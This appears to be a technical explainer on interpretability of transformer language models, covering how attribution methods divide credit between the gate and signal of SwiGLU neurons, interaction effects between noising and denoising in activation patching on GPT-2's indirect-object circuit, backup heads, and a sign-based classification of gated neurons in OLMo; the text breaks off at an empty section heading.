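In this example, a neuron has a gate input of z = 4 and a signal of 5. The sigmoid of 4 is 0.982, so the gate is 4 × 0.982 = 3.93 and the activation is 19.64. An attention head supplied 2 of the gate input and 1 of the signal, and an earlier MLP supplied the other 2 of the gate input and the other 4 of the signal. The example treats the neuron's whole activation as credit to be passed back.

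1. Freeze the sigmoid at 0.982. The activation is now 0.982 × gate input × signal.
2. Multiply each factor by its gradient. The gate input receives 4 × (0.982 × 5) = 19.64, and the signal receives 5 × (0.982 × 4) = 19.64.
3. Halve both. Each side now has 9.82, and together they make up the activation.
4. Pass each half back in proportion to what the components supplied. The head receives 4.91 through the gate and 1.96 through the signal, a total of 6.87. The earlier MLP receives 4.91 and 7.86, a total of 12.77.

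The two totals add up to 19.64, but neither equals the effect of removing its component. Without the head, the gate input is 2 and the signal is 4, so the activation falls by 12.6. Without the earlier MLP, it falls by 17.9.

Freezing the sigmoid matters most when the gate is nearly closed. At z = −4, the gate is about −0.07 and the activation is −0.36. Swish slopes slightly downwards there, so multiplying the ordinary gradient by the gate input gives +1.05, which has the wrong sign and nearly three times the magnitude of the activation. With the sigmoid frozen, the same calculation gives −0.36 before halving.

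### Other ways to divide the credit

Researchers had faced the same choice some years earlier with gated recurrent networks. *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* (2019) defines four rules for the LSTM, a network of this kind that stores information in memory cells. One gives everything to the signal, two divide the credit according to the size of the factors, and the fourth is the half rule. For the neuron above, the main options give these results:

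| Rule | Credit to gate | Credit to signal | What the rule assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half rule | 9.82 | 9.82 | Both factors matter equally, whatever their values |
| All to the signal | 0 | 19.64 | The gate controls information but carries none |
| Frozen gate | 0 | 19.64 | The question concerns only what passes through the gate as it stands |
| Split by magnitude | 8.64 | 11.00 | The larger factor did more of the work |

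Freezing the gate and giving all credit to the signal are the same calculation with different justifications. Arras, Puri and colleagues point out the same equivalence for attention, where freezing the attention weights gives all the credit to the values.

*Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (Arras, Arjona-Medina et al., 2019) also gives a mathematical argument for assigning all the credit to the signal. The paper measures the product from the nearest point where it would be zero. An LSTM's sigmoid gate never reaches zero, so at that point the signal is zero and the gate is unchanged. The whole difference is therefore due to the signal. This argument does not fully carry over to SwiGLU, because a Swish gate is zero when its input is zero.

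A split by magnitude depends on arbitrary units. Multiplying a neuron's signal weights by 10 and dividing its output weights by 10 leaves the layer's function unchanged, but the gate's share falls from 44% to 7%. The problem is smaller where both factors have a fixed range. In *GAMER-MRIL identifies Disability-Related Brain Changes in Multiple Sclerosis*, Lu, Odry and colleagues (2023) used such a split for a network that multiplies a signal between −1 and 1 by a gate between 0 and 1. They rejected the all-to-signal rule because both factors help to determine the result. When they inverted the image regions with at least the top 40% of relevance values, the classifier's accuracy fell more for regions chosen by their split than for those chosen by the all-to-signal rule.

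The half rule did badly on LSTMs. Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues ranked the words in 1,849 sentences from film reviews and deleted up to five from each. Deleting the half rule's top-ranked words was barely better than deleting words at random, whereas the all-to-signal rule did as well as the best methods tested. They also trained 50 tiny networks, each with one memory cell, to add two numbers from a sequence. Credit under the all-to-signal rule correlated almost perfectly with the numbers. The half rule's correlations averaged 0.29 for the first number and 0.51 for the second.

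Repeated halving probably explains part of this failure. An LSTM multiplies its memory by a gate at every time step, and the half rule removes half of the remaining credit at each one. After ten steps, a stored number retains less than a thousandth of its original credit. In a transformer, the residual stream carries information past the gated MLPs. The gate and signal also read the same vector, so the credit for both returns to the same place.

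The all-to-signal rule failed on another of their tasks. An agent in a simple game collected coins, which earned a reward only if the agent had already picked up a moneybag. The LSTM trained to predict the reward opened a gate in response to the moneybag and then counted coins. The all-to-signal rule credited the coins but not the moneybag, while the half rule credited both.

### What the equal split assumes about the baseline

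The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, gives a more principled justification for the half rule. A factor's Shapley value is the average change it causes across every order in which the factors could change from a baseline to their actual values. With a baseline of zero, changing a first leaves the product at zero because b is still zero, while changing a second takes the product from zero to ab. The average is ab/2, and the same holds for b.

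Now let the baselines be a₀ and b₀. If a changes first, it adds (a − a₀)b₀. If it changes second, it adds (a − a₀)b. Its Shapley value is the average of the two:

(a − a₀)(b + b₀)/2

Integrated gradients, a common attribution method, gives the same answer. It moves both factors along a straight line from the baseline to their actual values and adds up the effect of the gradient on the way. With t running from 0 to 1, the second factor is b₀ + t(b − b₀), so the credit for a is

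(a − a₀) ∫₀¹ [b₀ + t(b − b₀)] dt = (a − a₀)(b + b₀)/2

This credit and the matching credit for b add up to ab − a₀b₀, the full change in the product. The two credits can be unequal, and if b is the same in both cases, a gets all the credit.

RelP takes its activation differences from a second prompt but keeps the coefficient that the half rule derives from a zero baseline. It therefore assigns a credit of (a − a₀)b/2 to a, without the term that contains b₀. The table below applies the rules to the neuron with gate input 4 and signal 5, assuming the output measure is the neuron's activation.

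| Change on the second prompt | True change | Ordinary gradient | RelP's rules | Frozen gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate input falls from 4 to 2 | −10.83 | −10.53 | −4.91 | 0 |
| Signal falls from 5 to 3 | −7.86 | −7.86 | −3.93 | −7.86 |
| Both of these changes | −14.36 | −18.38 | −8.84 | −7.86 |
| Both fall to zero | −19.64 | −40.69 | −19.64 | −19.64 |

When both factors fall to zero, RelP's rules are exact, while the ordinary gradient gives about twice the true change. When only one factor moves, the gradient is accurate and RelP's rules give about half the true change. A comparison of two similar prompts is often closer to the first two rows than to the last.

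### How closely RelP matches real patching

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested RelP on the indirect-object task in eight models (three sizes of GPT-2, two Pythia models, two Qwen2 models and Gemma2-2B), using 100 pairs of prompts in which the two names swap roles. For each model, they computed the effects of patching the residual stream, attention outputs and MLP outputs, then measured how well the two fast methods' estimates correlated with the results of real activation patching.

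RelP had the higher correlation in 23 of the 24 comparisons. The exception was attention outputs in GPT-2 small, where its correlation was 0.962 and attribution patching's was 0.979. The paper's abstract highlights the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, where the correlation was 0.006 with attribution patching and 0.956 with RelP. GPT-2 has no gated MLPs, so this improvement must come from the rules for normalisation and activation functions, not the half rule. An appendix confirms that RelP applied the half rule only to the Qwen2 and Gemma2 models.

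| Model | MLP design | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | Standard | 0.740 → 0.853 | 0.461 → 0.965 | 0.006 → 0.956 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | Gated | 0.684 → 0.922 | 0.933 → 0.965 | 0.717 → 0.981 |
| Qwen2-7B | Gated | 0.230 → 0.549 | 0.395 → 0.569 | 0.471 → 0.622 |
| Gemma2-2B | Gated | 0.391 → 0.769 | 0.942 → 0.956 | 0.910 → 0.952 |

Each cell shows the correlation for attribution patching, then for RelP. The gains on gated models are substantial, especially in the residual stream, but these models also received the normalisation and activation rules. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues did not run RelP without the half rule, so we can't tell from their results how much it contributed. Qwen2-7B, the largest model, had the lowest RelP correlations at all three sites. Even at its best site, where the correlation was 0.622, RelP accounted for only about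 39% of the variance in the patching effects.

Correlation also doesn't measure scale. If RelP estimated every effect at half its true size, its correlation with real patching would still be perfect. The experiment can show that RelP ranks components well, but not that it divides the right amount of credit between gate and signal. RelP also didn't keep the total credit fixed in this experiment, because the researchers used no special rule for attention, so it could still count credit twice at attention's products.

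The paper's other experiment, on subject-verb agreement, does not test the half rule either, because it used Pythia-70M, which also has standard MLPs. RelP found circuits of features about as faithful to the model as those found with integrated gradients, which needed ten steps. This supports RelP as a method that takes little compute.

### Tests of the rule itself

Edin and colleagues ran the closest thing to a direct test. Their method halves the gradient at three kinds of product: query with key, attention weight with value, and gate with signal. They removed the halving, kept the rest of the method, and measured how much deleting the highest-ranked input tokens affected the model's prediction. The score was worse without the halving in all 30 pairings of five Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with six datasets. For Gemma-2 2B on a set of yes-or-no questions, it fell from 0.59 to 0.09.

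This is good evidence that correcting for double-counting helps. It doesn't show how much the gate's correction contributes, because the researchers removed all three divisions together. They also compared halving only with no correction, so the result doesn't show whether halving works better than freezing the gate, which would also have removed the double-counting.

Arora and colleagues, who use RelP to find circuits of individual neurons, also tried it on larger components of Llama 3.1, which has gated MLPs. They used a public benchmark that measures how far a circuit's behaviour departs from the full model's, so lower scores are better. RelP with its whole set of rules, including the half rule, averaged 0.08 over five tasks, the same as the simpler method of attribution patching with ordinary gradients.

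Comparisons of the half rule with freezing in attention have given mixed results. Arras, Puri and colleagues tested whether each method gave the most credit to a verb's subject when a model chose between the verb's singular and plural forms. One method froze the attention weights. The other, AttnLRP, used the half rule for products and a separate rule for the softmax. A score of 1 would mean that the subject always received the most credit. In Llama-3.2-1B, AttnLRP scored 0.814 and freezing scored 0.533, but in GPT-2 small, AttnLRP scored 0.634 and freezing scored 0.706. The researchers could not explain the difference. Llama's gated MLPs are one possible cause, but the comparison did not isolate their effect.

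The result also depends on the test. In BERT, an older language model, AttnLRP was better at finding the subject. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared the same two approaches in BERT on film reviews, checking how well they matched the effect of removing each token. Freezing the attention weights matched better, mainly in the middle and later layers.

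### When it matters which factor changed

Requiring the credits to add up to the output does not determine how to divide them, because many splits have the same total. You et al. show this with the numbers 2, 3 and 4, whose product is 24. If a network multiplies the first two and then the third, splitting the credit equally at each multiplication gives credits of 6, 6 and 12. If it multiplies the last two first, the credits are 12, 6 and 6. Both sets add up to 24, and both networks compute the same function. In either network, setting any one of the numbers to zero lowers the output by 24.

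A SwiGLU neuron is also a product of three numbers: the gate input, its sigmoid and the signal. RelP freezes the sigmoid and splits the credit equally between the other two. If we instead multiplied the sigmoid and signal first, then multiplied the result by the gate input, and halved the credit at both steps, the gate input would get half and the sigmoid and signal a quarter each. Since the sigmoid depends only on the gate input, three quarters of the credit would go to the gate. In the example neuron, this is 14.73 for the gate and 4.91 for the signal, which also adds up to 19.64. The equal split therefore results from freezing the sigmoid, and is weak evidence of how the neuron works.

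The choice of split often does little harm. When a researcher ranks earlier components by importance, moving credit between the gate and the signal hardly changes the ranking if each component's share of the gate input is similar to its share of the signal. Edin and colleagues call division by two an oversimplification because components may contribute more to one factor than to the other. In the extreme case, where a component writes only to the gate, freezing the gate gives that component no credit, while the half rule gives it half the activation regardless of how it affects the gate.

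The distinction matters more when the researcher wants to change the model's behaviour or predict it on other prompts. The researcher has to close a neuron's gate to stop it from acting in one context, but change the sign of its signal to reverse what it writes. A researcher who knows only that an earlier head received 6.87 units of credit cannot tell whether the head affects the neuron's gate or its signal. In the moneybag game, the coins and the moneybag both deserved credit, but an extra coin adds to the reward only if the agent already has the moneybag.

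For a single neuron, no rule for dividing credit is necessary, because the two forward passes of attribution patching already record both factors on both prompts. In the third row of the table of changes, the gate falls from 3.93 to 1.76 and the signal from 5 to 3. Changing only the gate lowers the activation by 10.83, and changing only the signal lowers it by 7.86. The actual fall is 14.36, so the interaction effect is +4.33. The Shapley value and integrated gradients both assign half of this effect to each factor, which gives each a single number but hides how much of the change depended on both.

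## Interaction effects in activation patching

In the SwiGLU neuron above, changing the gate and the signal together had a smaller effect than the sum of their separate effects. Attention heads and MLPs can interact in the same way, and a head's measured importance then depends on which patching experiment a researcher runs. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured how much this matters for the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small, in which name mover heads copy "Mary" to the end of the sentence.

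### Noising and denoising

Patching uses two prompts. On the clean prompt the model shows the behaviour under study. The corrupted prompt differs in some detail that removes the behaviour. A researcher can then move an activation in either direction:

- Noising starts from the clean run and overwrites one component's activation with its corrupted value. A large drop in the output measure means that the model relied on the component.
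- Denoising starts from the corrupted run and inserts the component's clean activation. A large rise means that the component can restore the behaviour, at least in part, without further help.

The two experiments agree if everything adds up, but not if the output is a product. Take y = ab, with clean values a = 2 and b = 3 and corrupted values of 1 for both. There are four possible runs:

| | b clean (3) | b corrupted (1) |
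|---|---|---|
| a clean (2) | 6 | 2 |
| a corrupted (1) | 3 | 1 |

Suppose a model's output is the product ab, with a = 2 and b = 3 on the clean input and a = b = 1 on the corrupted input. Noising a in the clean run lowers the output from 6 to 3, an effect of 3. Denoising a in the corrupted run raises the output from 1 to 2, an effect of 1. The two effects differ by 2, which is the product of the changes in a and b, (2 − 1) × (3 − 1).

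In a transformer, b becomes everything that bypasses the component. For an attention head, this is the residual stream entering its layer plus the outputs of the other heads in that layer. Let Y(component, bypass) be the output measure when each is in its clean or corrupted state. Then

noising effect = Y(clean, clean) − Y(corrupted, clean)

denoising effect = Y(clean, corrupted) − Y(corrupted, corrupted)

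interaction = noising effect − denoising effect

Vaidyanathan and colleagues take the denoising effect as the component's own effect, because the bypass stays at its corrupted value during denoising. Noising therefore measures the component's own effect plus the interaction. This choice is partly a convention. One could equally treat 3 as the effect of a in the example and say that denoising misses part of it. The interaction is the same either way, and computing it after running one of the two experiments takes only one more patched run per component.

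### What determines the size of the interaction

For smooth models there is an exact formula. Let δ_M be the change in the component's output between the two prompts and δ_B the change in the bypass. Then

interaction = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B

Here H̄ is the matrix of second derivatives of the output measure with respect to the residual stream, averaged over the region between the four runs. A second derivative measures curvature, or how quickly a slope changes. For y = ab, the slope with respect to a is b, which rises by 1 for each unit increase in b, so the formula gives 1 × 1 × 2 = 2. The formula also implies that the interaction cannot exceed the size of one change times the size of the other times the greatest curvature in the region. The interaction is zero if either change is zero or if the later computation is linear between the runs.

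This formula can give a nonzero interaction even if the model never multiplies two activations. Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(a + b − 1), where a and b are each 0 or 1. It outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1. Noising a from (1, 1) removes the whole output, while denoising a from (0, 0) restores none of it, so the interaction is 1. The neuron only adds its inputs and applies an activation function, but for these inputs its output equals the product of a and b. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove the curvature formula for models built from softmax, normalisation, GELU and SwiGLU, any of which can produce the curvature.

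Since the interaction depends on how far the activations move, a researcher can shrink it by choosing a corrupted prompt close to the clean one. When the corruption swapped individual tokens for similar ones, interactions in the indirect-object circuit nearly disappeared and the noising and denoising rankings almost matched. But all four of the circuit's induction heads also fell out of the top 26 heads, including one that noising had ranked second with a different corruption.

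### The indirect-object circuit measured again

For the main experiment, the researchers made 1,000 pairs of prompts. Each corrupted prompt used the same sentence template with new names, none of them repeated. The output measure was the logit difference, the model's score for the correct name minus its score for the repeated one. They ran both experiments on each of the 144 heads. In the table, L9H9 means head 9 in layer 9, counting from zero, and each ranking goes from the most helpful head to the most harmful.

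| Head | Role in the circuit | Denoising effect (rank) | Interaction | Noising effect (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | 2.58 (1) | −2.28 | 0.29 (12) |
| L9H6 | Name mover | 1.09 (2) | −1.56 | −0.47 (142) |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.02 (133) | 1.24 | 1.21 (1) |
| L5H5 | Induction | 0.02 (19) | 1.06 | 1.08 (2) |
| L4H11 | Previous token | 0.00 (62) | 0.45 | 0.45 (7) |
| L10H7 | Negative name mover | −1.61 (144) | 0.37 | −1.25 (144) |

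Inserting the output of the name mover head L9H9 into a corrupted run moves the model toward the right answer more than inserting any other head's output does. Removing that output from a clean run barely hurts performance, because the rest of the model compensates for most of the loss. L9H6 is the second most helpful head by one of these measures and the third most harmful by the other.

The circuit's nine heads that detect the repeated name (duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads) have the opposite pattern. Their output does little in a run where the later heads have no repetition to work with, so almost all of their effect is interaction. The 26 highest-ranked heads include all nine when ranked by noising, but only L5H5 when ranked by denoising.

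Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that the rank correlation between the two rankings ranged from 0.996 to about 0.10 across the tasks and models they tested. Depending on the task and model, the choice of experiment can make almost no difference to the ranking of components or produce an almost unrelated one.

Groups of heads interact too. Ablating the 26 heads of the circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The drop was smaller with all heads ablated on 860 of the 1,000 pairs, so this was not an artefact of averaging. While the circuit is intact, the other 118 heads help the model slightly, and ablating them lowers the logit difference by 1.44. Once the circuit is ablated, they shift the output towards the wrong name, and ablating them raises the logit difference by 1.08. This limits a common test of a circuit, in which the researcher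 ablates everything outside it and checks that the behaviour survives. The test is a noising experiment on the outside heads, so it shows only what they do when the circuit is present.

*The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) also analyzes ten heads from the same circuit, separating pairs that cooperate from pairs that can replace each other. Induction and S-inhibition heads cooperated most strongly, while duplicate-token and induction heads were the most interchangeable. Three heads, including L9H9, had almost no effect when patched one at a time but contributed substantially in pairs.

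### Backup heads

Wang and colleagues found in 2022 that GPT-2 small often still predicted the right name after they knocked out its name movers. Other heads then contributed more to the answer. They called these backup name movers and listed eight, using a threshold they described as arbitrary. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest thinking of a head and its backup as an OR gate, in which either input is enough. Noising one input changes nothing because the other is still clean, while denoising either one restores the output. They cite an estimate that the backup restores only about 70% of what the original head supplied, so noising the original head still has an effect but makes it look less than a third as important as it is.

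An OR gate has a negative interaction, and the four backup heads that most resemble name movers all have negative interactions too. Noising moves three of them from ranks 4–12 down to ranks 15–26. The fourth, L9H0, starts in the same range but falls to 128th, so it would be left out of a circuit selected by rank.

Three of these four heads do not stand in for the name movers. Their effects changed by at most 0.02 when the researchers ablated the name movers first. The better examples of backup were heads whose individual interactions were small or absent. Once the name movers were ablated, the effect of L10H2 grew from 0.05 to 0.31, and L11H2 changed from harming the task (−0.36) to helping it (+0.24). A head's individual interaction compares it with the rest of the model as a whole, so a negative value can't identify the head's partner. The researchers had to ablate chosen groups of heads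 to identify it.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that backup comes from counterweights, later heads that already push against the name movers' contribution in the unmodified model, rather than from a response to damage. Removing a name mover also removes the push against it, and the resulting recovery looks like repair. All the backup heads that met the paper's criterion were counterweights. The paper also observes that zeroing an activation, replacing it with an average and replacing it with a value from another prompt shift it by different amounts, which experimenters rarely control. By the curvature formula, different shifts should produce different interactions.

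The counterweight account fits the negative name mover L10H7, whose noising effect changed from −1.25 to +0.27 after the researchers ablated the name movers. But a counterweight of constant strength cannot explain the figures for L9H9. If later heads always cancelled 70% of its output, noising and denoising would both measure the remaining 30%. The two effects differ by 2.28, so something after L9H9 must respond to its output differently in the clean and corrupted runs.

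Compensation also occurs outside this circuit. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports that ablating the five strongest induction heads never eliminated the benefit a model gets from seeing a random sequence twice. Ablation removed 63.7% of the benefit in the most affected model, but only 4.7% in GPT-2 medium and 3.6% in GPT-2 large.

### XOR and cheaper tests

Raising an input to an AND or OR gate never lowers the output, but raising an input to an XOR gate can. XOR outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1, so raising the second input from 0 to 1 raises the output if the first is 0 and lowers it if the first is 1. Averaged over both cases, the second input appears to have no effect, although the output can't be predicted without it. MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris use XOR as their basic example in a forum post on attributing behaviour to interactions.

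With clean inputs (1, 1) and corrupted inputs (0, 0), XOR gives 0 on both prompts. Noising one input raises the output to 1, which counts as an effect of −1. Denoising it also raises the output to 1, an effect of +1. The interaction is −2, the coefficient of ab when XOR is written as a + b − 2ab. The effect of the name mover L9H6 also reverses sign. A gated neuron can produce the same reversal, because opening its gate raises the activation when the signal is positive and lowers it when the signal is negative.

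A complete account of a model's interactions would need a term for every group of components. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads and vastly more larger groups. MacLeod and colleagues propose a check that needs fewer ablations: ablate a set of heads together, and compare the result with the sum of the effects of ablating each alone. For ten heads this takes 11 ablations, whereas testing every pair would take 45 on top of the ten single ones. A mismatch proves that some heads in the set interact, but doesn't show which. A match is weaker evidence that none do, since interactions of opposite sign could cancel.

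Their companion paper, *Generalized Wick Decompositions* (2023), shows how to split any function into contributions from single inputs, pairs and larger groups. For the product xy of two independent inputs, the pair's contribution is (x − x̄)(y − ȳ), where x̄ and ȳ are averages over a chosen set of inputs. This is again the product of two changes, with averages in place of the values from a single corrupted prompt.

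The direction of a mismatch is informative but easy to misread. In the example with y = ab, noising both factors lowers the output by 5, while noising them separately lowers it by 3 and 4. The joint effect is smaller than the sum of 7 because noising either factor also removes part of the other's contribution. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found such a shortfall for all 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head and one of the nine heads that supply its information, as expected for components in series. When components can replace each other, the joint effect is larger than the sum.

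*Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026) applied the same test to attention heads and MLP neurons in medical language models. In AlphaMed-8B, the joint effect fell short of the sum of the separate effects by 24%, which the paper attributes to redundancy between the heads and the neurons. A serial dependency would explain the shortfall at least as well, since losing one of two redundant parts should do little harm while the other still works. The paper cautions that it made this measurement only once.

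*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) infers interactions from two ordinary circuit searches, one by noising and one by denoising. It classifies a connection as part of an AND gate if only noising finds it, an OR gate if only denoising finds it, and an adder if both do. In the paper's experiments, OR gates typically linked backup paths for one function, and AND gates linked paths with different necessary functions. This method scales much better than testing pairs, but it requires comparable thresholds for the two searches, because a mismatch makes adders look like gates. It also has no category for XOR or for heads that harm the task only when others are active, such as the negative name movers. For example, ablating the S-inhibition head L8H6 halves the harm done by the negative name mover L10H7, from −1.25 to −0.62.

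### Compensation inside the softmax

Backup can also occur within a single attention head. Suppose a head attends to three tokens with weights 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The first two tokens carry the same information, and the three values are 1, 1 and 0, so the head outputs 1. If a researcher removes the attention score of either of the first two tokens, the softmax moves its weight to the other, and the output is still 1. Removing both scores moves all the weight to the third token, and the output falls to 0. In the previous section's test, the two separate effects add up to 0 and the joint effect is 1.

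Edin and colleagues call this attention self-repair, and show that it misleads gradient-based estimates as well as patching. If z is the output, sⱼ the attention weight on token j and gⱼ the rate at which z changes with that weight, the gradient for the token's score is

∂z/∂aⱼ = sⱼ Σₖ sₖ (gⱼ − gₖ)

The difference in brackets is zero for tokens that contribute equally. It can be large for the ignored tokens, but their weights sₖ are close to zero. The gradient is therefore almost zero for the scores that the output jointly depends on.

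Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM) changes only the backward pass. It halves the gradient at products and, to account for self-repair, recomputes the softmax at a higher temperature, which makes the attention weights more even. At GIM's temperature of 2, for example, weights of 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01 become 0.467, 0.467 and 0.066. The product of a useful token's weight and the ignored token's weight rises from 0.005 to 0.031, so more of the gradient remains.

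Edin and colleagues found self-repair in every input they examined, on average between 65 and 1,200 times per input depending on the model and dataset. The counts depend on cut-offs they chose for convenience, but in these cases, ablating the two largest scores together consistently had a larger effect than would be expected from ablating each separately. On a public benchmark for finding circuits, GIM averaged 2.13 on a measure where higher is better, compared with 1.56 for the best competing method they could run on every task and 0.93 for attribution patching. On a second measure, which ignores whether a component helps or harms, GIM did about as well as integrated gradients.

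The temperature change probably accounts for little of that lead. When Edin and colleagues removed it and repeated their token-deletion test on five models and six datasets, the test score fell in 17 of the 30 pairings, rose in nine and stayed the same in four. Removing the halving had lowered the test score in all 30. Raising the temperature also relies on the assumption that all the interacting scores change together. The researchers acknowledge that this assumption is wrong for measuring the effect of changing only one.

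### Whether gated models interact more

GPT-2 has no gated MLPs, so they can't explain any of the interactions in its indirect-object circuit. Its attention heads multiply activations, but its MLPs also interact. Vaidyanathan and colleagues studied GPT-2 small on a task where it must complete a span of years with a later year. Ablating the second MLP lowered the output measure by 0.374, ablating the third lowered it by 0.517, and ablating both lowered it by 1.107, about 0.22 more than the sum of the separate effects. Replacing every gated MLP with a standard one would therefore not make patching effects additive.

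Gating could still make interactions larger, and the curvature formula gives some reason to expect that. A GELU neuron with an input of 4 is almost linear, with a second derivative of about −0.002, so two components that both feed it have nearly additive effects. In a SwiGLU neuron with a gate input of 4, the slope with respect to the signal rises by about 1.05 for each unit of gate input. If one component feeds the gate and another feeds the signal, their interaction at that neuron is roughly the product of the changes they cause. A gated neuron therefore remains curved when fully active, while a standard neuron is strongly curved only near its threshold. A bilinear layer has the same curvature everywhere, and an analyst can read it from the weights. These curvatures are not enough to predict the total interaction in a trained model, which also depends on which components feed which neurons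 and on all the downstream computation.

No study appears to have measured how interaction effects in activation patching differ between gated and ungated MLPs. Vaidyanathan and colleagues included both gated models (Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1) and ungated ones, but they did not compare the two designs, and the models also differ in many other ways. A fair test would be to train two models that are identical except for the kind of MLP, then patch both on the same prompts.

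The closest work, *Closed Gates Leak* (Dam and Gopalakrishnan, 2026), examines a different quantity, the partial opposition between what adjacent layers write to the residual stream. It compares ten gated models with four ungated ones and traces the opposition in the gated models mainly to closed gates. A closed Swish gate takes small negative values rather than zero, so many neurons write a small negative multiple of their signal back against the direction they read. Setting those negative values to zero in one MLP moved the cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' outputs from about −0.2 to about 0.

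When a layer partly cancels the previous layer's output, ablating that output also removes the cancellation, which researchers could mistake for backup. But the layer cancels random directions nearly as strongly, so the effect has little to do with the task. If the cancellation is equally strong on the clean and corrupted prompts, it weakens both noising and denoising effects and adds nothing to the interaction.

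## Reading gated neurons in trained language models

Patching can show that a gated neuron matters to a behaviour, but not what the neuron reads or writes. Three vectors determine that: the gate vector ℓ, the signal vector r and the output vector d, which is the neuron's column in D. The neuron adds

s(ℓ·x) × (r·x) × d

to the residual stream. Researchers have compared these vectors in trained models such as OLMo and Llama, and have also traced circuits whose parts are single neurons.

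### Four combinations of sign

Swish has the same sign as its input, so the gate and the signal can each be positive or negative.

| Gate input | Gate | Signal | Activation | Effect on the residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.93 | 5 | 19.64 | Adds a large multiple of d |
| 4 | 3.93 | −5 | −19.64 | Subtracts a large multiple of d |
| −1 | −0.27 | 5 | −1.34 | Subtracts a small multiple of d |
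| −1 | −0.27 | −5 | 1.34 | Adds a small multiple of d |

The signal is a linear function of the neuron's input, so a negative signal can reverse the sign of the neuron's output without limiting its size. A negative gate also reverses the sign, but only weakly, because Swish never falls below about −0.28.

Researchers use "the neuron's activation" for two different numbers. Arora and colleagues mean the product of gate and signal. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (Tang, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which trains language models to report their own internal values, uses the term for the gate alone. The gate is 3.93 in the first two rows of the table, so a model that reported it perfectly would give the same answer whether the neuron was adding 19.64 times d or subtracting it. Tang and colleagues chose the gate as a continuous measure of how active a neuron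 is, which is reasonable for their purpose. But they cite the sparse circuits of Arora and colleagues as a reason to study such values, and those circuits consist of products of gate and signal.

### Six classes of neuron

Gerstner and Schütze classify each gated neuron by the angles between its three vectors. They measure each angle by its cosine, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite vectors. They treat a cosine as clearly different from zero if it is above 0.5 or below −0.5.

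Reversing both r and d leaves the neuron's output unchanged because the two minus signs cancel. But it flips the sign of the cosine between ℓ and d, so only the size of that cosine matters. The signal and output can therefore be related in three ways, and the gate and output in two, which makes six classes. The last column gives the word that an example neuron in OLMo-7B promotes or suppresses.

| Class | Cosine of r and d | Size of cosine of ℓ and d | What the neuron does when its gate is open | Example |
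|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | Above 0.5 | Above 0.5 | Strengthens the direction it detects | "review" |
| Conditional enrichment | Above 0.5 | Up to 0.5 | Strengthens the signal direction if a separate gate condition holds | "well" |
| Depletion | Below −0.5 | Above 0.5 | Weakens the direction it detects | "again" |
| Conditional depletion | Below −0.5 | Up to 0.5 | Weakens the signal direction if a separate gate condition holds | "these" |
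| Proportional change | Between −0.5 and 0.5 | Above 0.5 | Adds or subtracts the gate direction, in proportion to the signal | "when" |
| Orthogonal output | Between −0.5 and 0.5 | Up to 0.5 | Writes a direction unlike either one it reads | "there" |

The angle between ℓ and r usually follows from the angles they each make with d. When it doesn't, Gerstner and Schütze call the neuron atypical. For example, if ℓ and r are at right angles and d lies halfway between them, both have a cosine of 0.71 with d, and the neuron is an atypical enrichment neuron.

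The cosine threshold of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, which Gerstner and Schütze call permissive. But two random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions almost always have a cosine near zero, so a cosine of 0.5 is very unlikely to arise by chance.

In most neurons ℓ and r are nearly at right angles, yet in several of the examples both seem to test for the same concept. Gerstner and Schütze call this double checking. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles, but each has a cosine of 0.71 with (1, 1). If a neuron used (1, 0) for both readings, its gate and signal would both be positive on half of the plane, but if it used one vector for each reading, both would be positive on only a quarter. Multiplying the two readings therefore lets a neuron detect a concept more precisely than either reading could alone.

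### A depletion neuron at work

One idealised depletion neuron, for a direction u that stands for "again", has ℓ = −u, r = −u and d = u. We assume that u has length 1 and ignore normalisation.

If the residual stream's component along u is −1, the gate input and the signal are both 1. Swish(1) is 0.73, so the neuron adds 0.73u and shrinks the component to −0.27, an effect called depletion.

If the component is +1, the gate input and the signal are both −1. Swish(−1) is −0.27, so the product is +0.27 and the component grows to 1.27. The same neuron now weakly strengthens what it detects, because its gate is negative.

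Neuron 9634 in the last layer of OLMo-7B is a real example. Its output vector points towards "again", while its gate and signal vectors both point away from "again" and have a cosine of 0.72 with each other. These weights suggest that the gate and signal should usually have the same sign. If inputs pointed equally often in every direction, the signs would differ only 25% of the time.

*GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026) presents a tool for checking such expectations against text. Gerstner and Schütze ran OLMo on about 20 million tokens, counted how often each sign combination occurred in each neuron, and saved the strongest examples of each. For the "again" neuron, the gate was positive and the signal negative on 67.7% of tokens. In these cases the neuron suppresses "again", and in the strongest examples the next word was usually an adverb such as "meanwhile", "instead" or "later". Gerstner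 and Schütze had suggested in 2025 that the neuron stops the model from predicting "again" where one of these similar words belongs.

Both factors were negative on 17.3% of tokens. The strongest examples of this combination were the easiest to interpret, because "again" was often the correct next word or at least a plausible one, as after "once". In these examples the neuron reinforced "again", as the idealised neuron does when its gate is negative. The two combinations with a positive signal showed no obvious pattern.

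An older tool that recorded only a neuron's largest positive and negative activations would have missed the cases in which the neuron promotes "again", because a negative gate keeps those activations small. These cases are good evidence that the small negative values of Swish can have a function, though they come from one neuron that Gerstner and Schütze chose partly because its output was easy to read.

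### Where the classes occur

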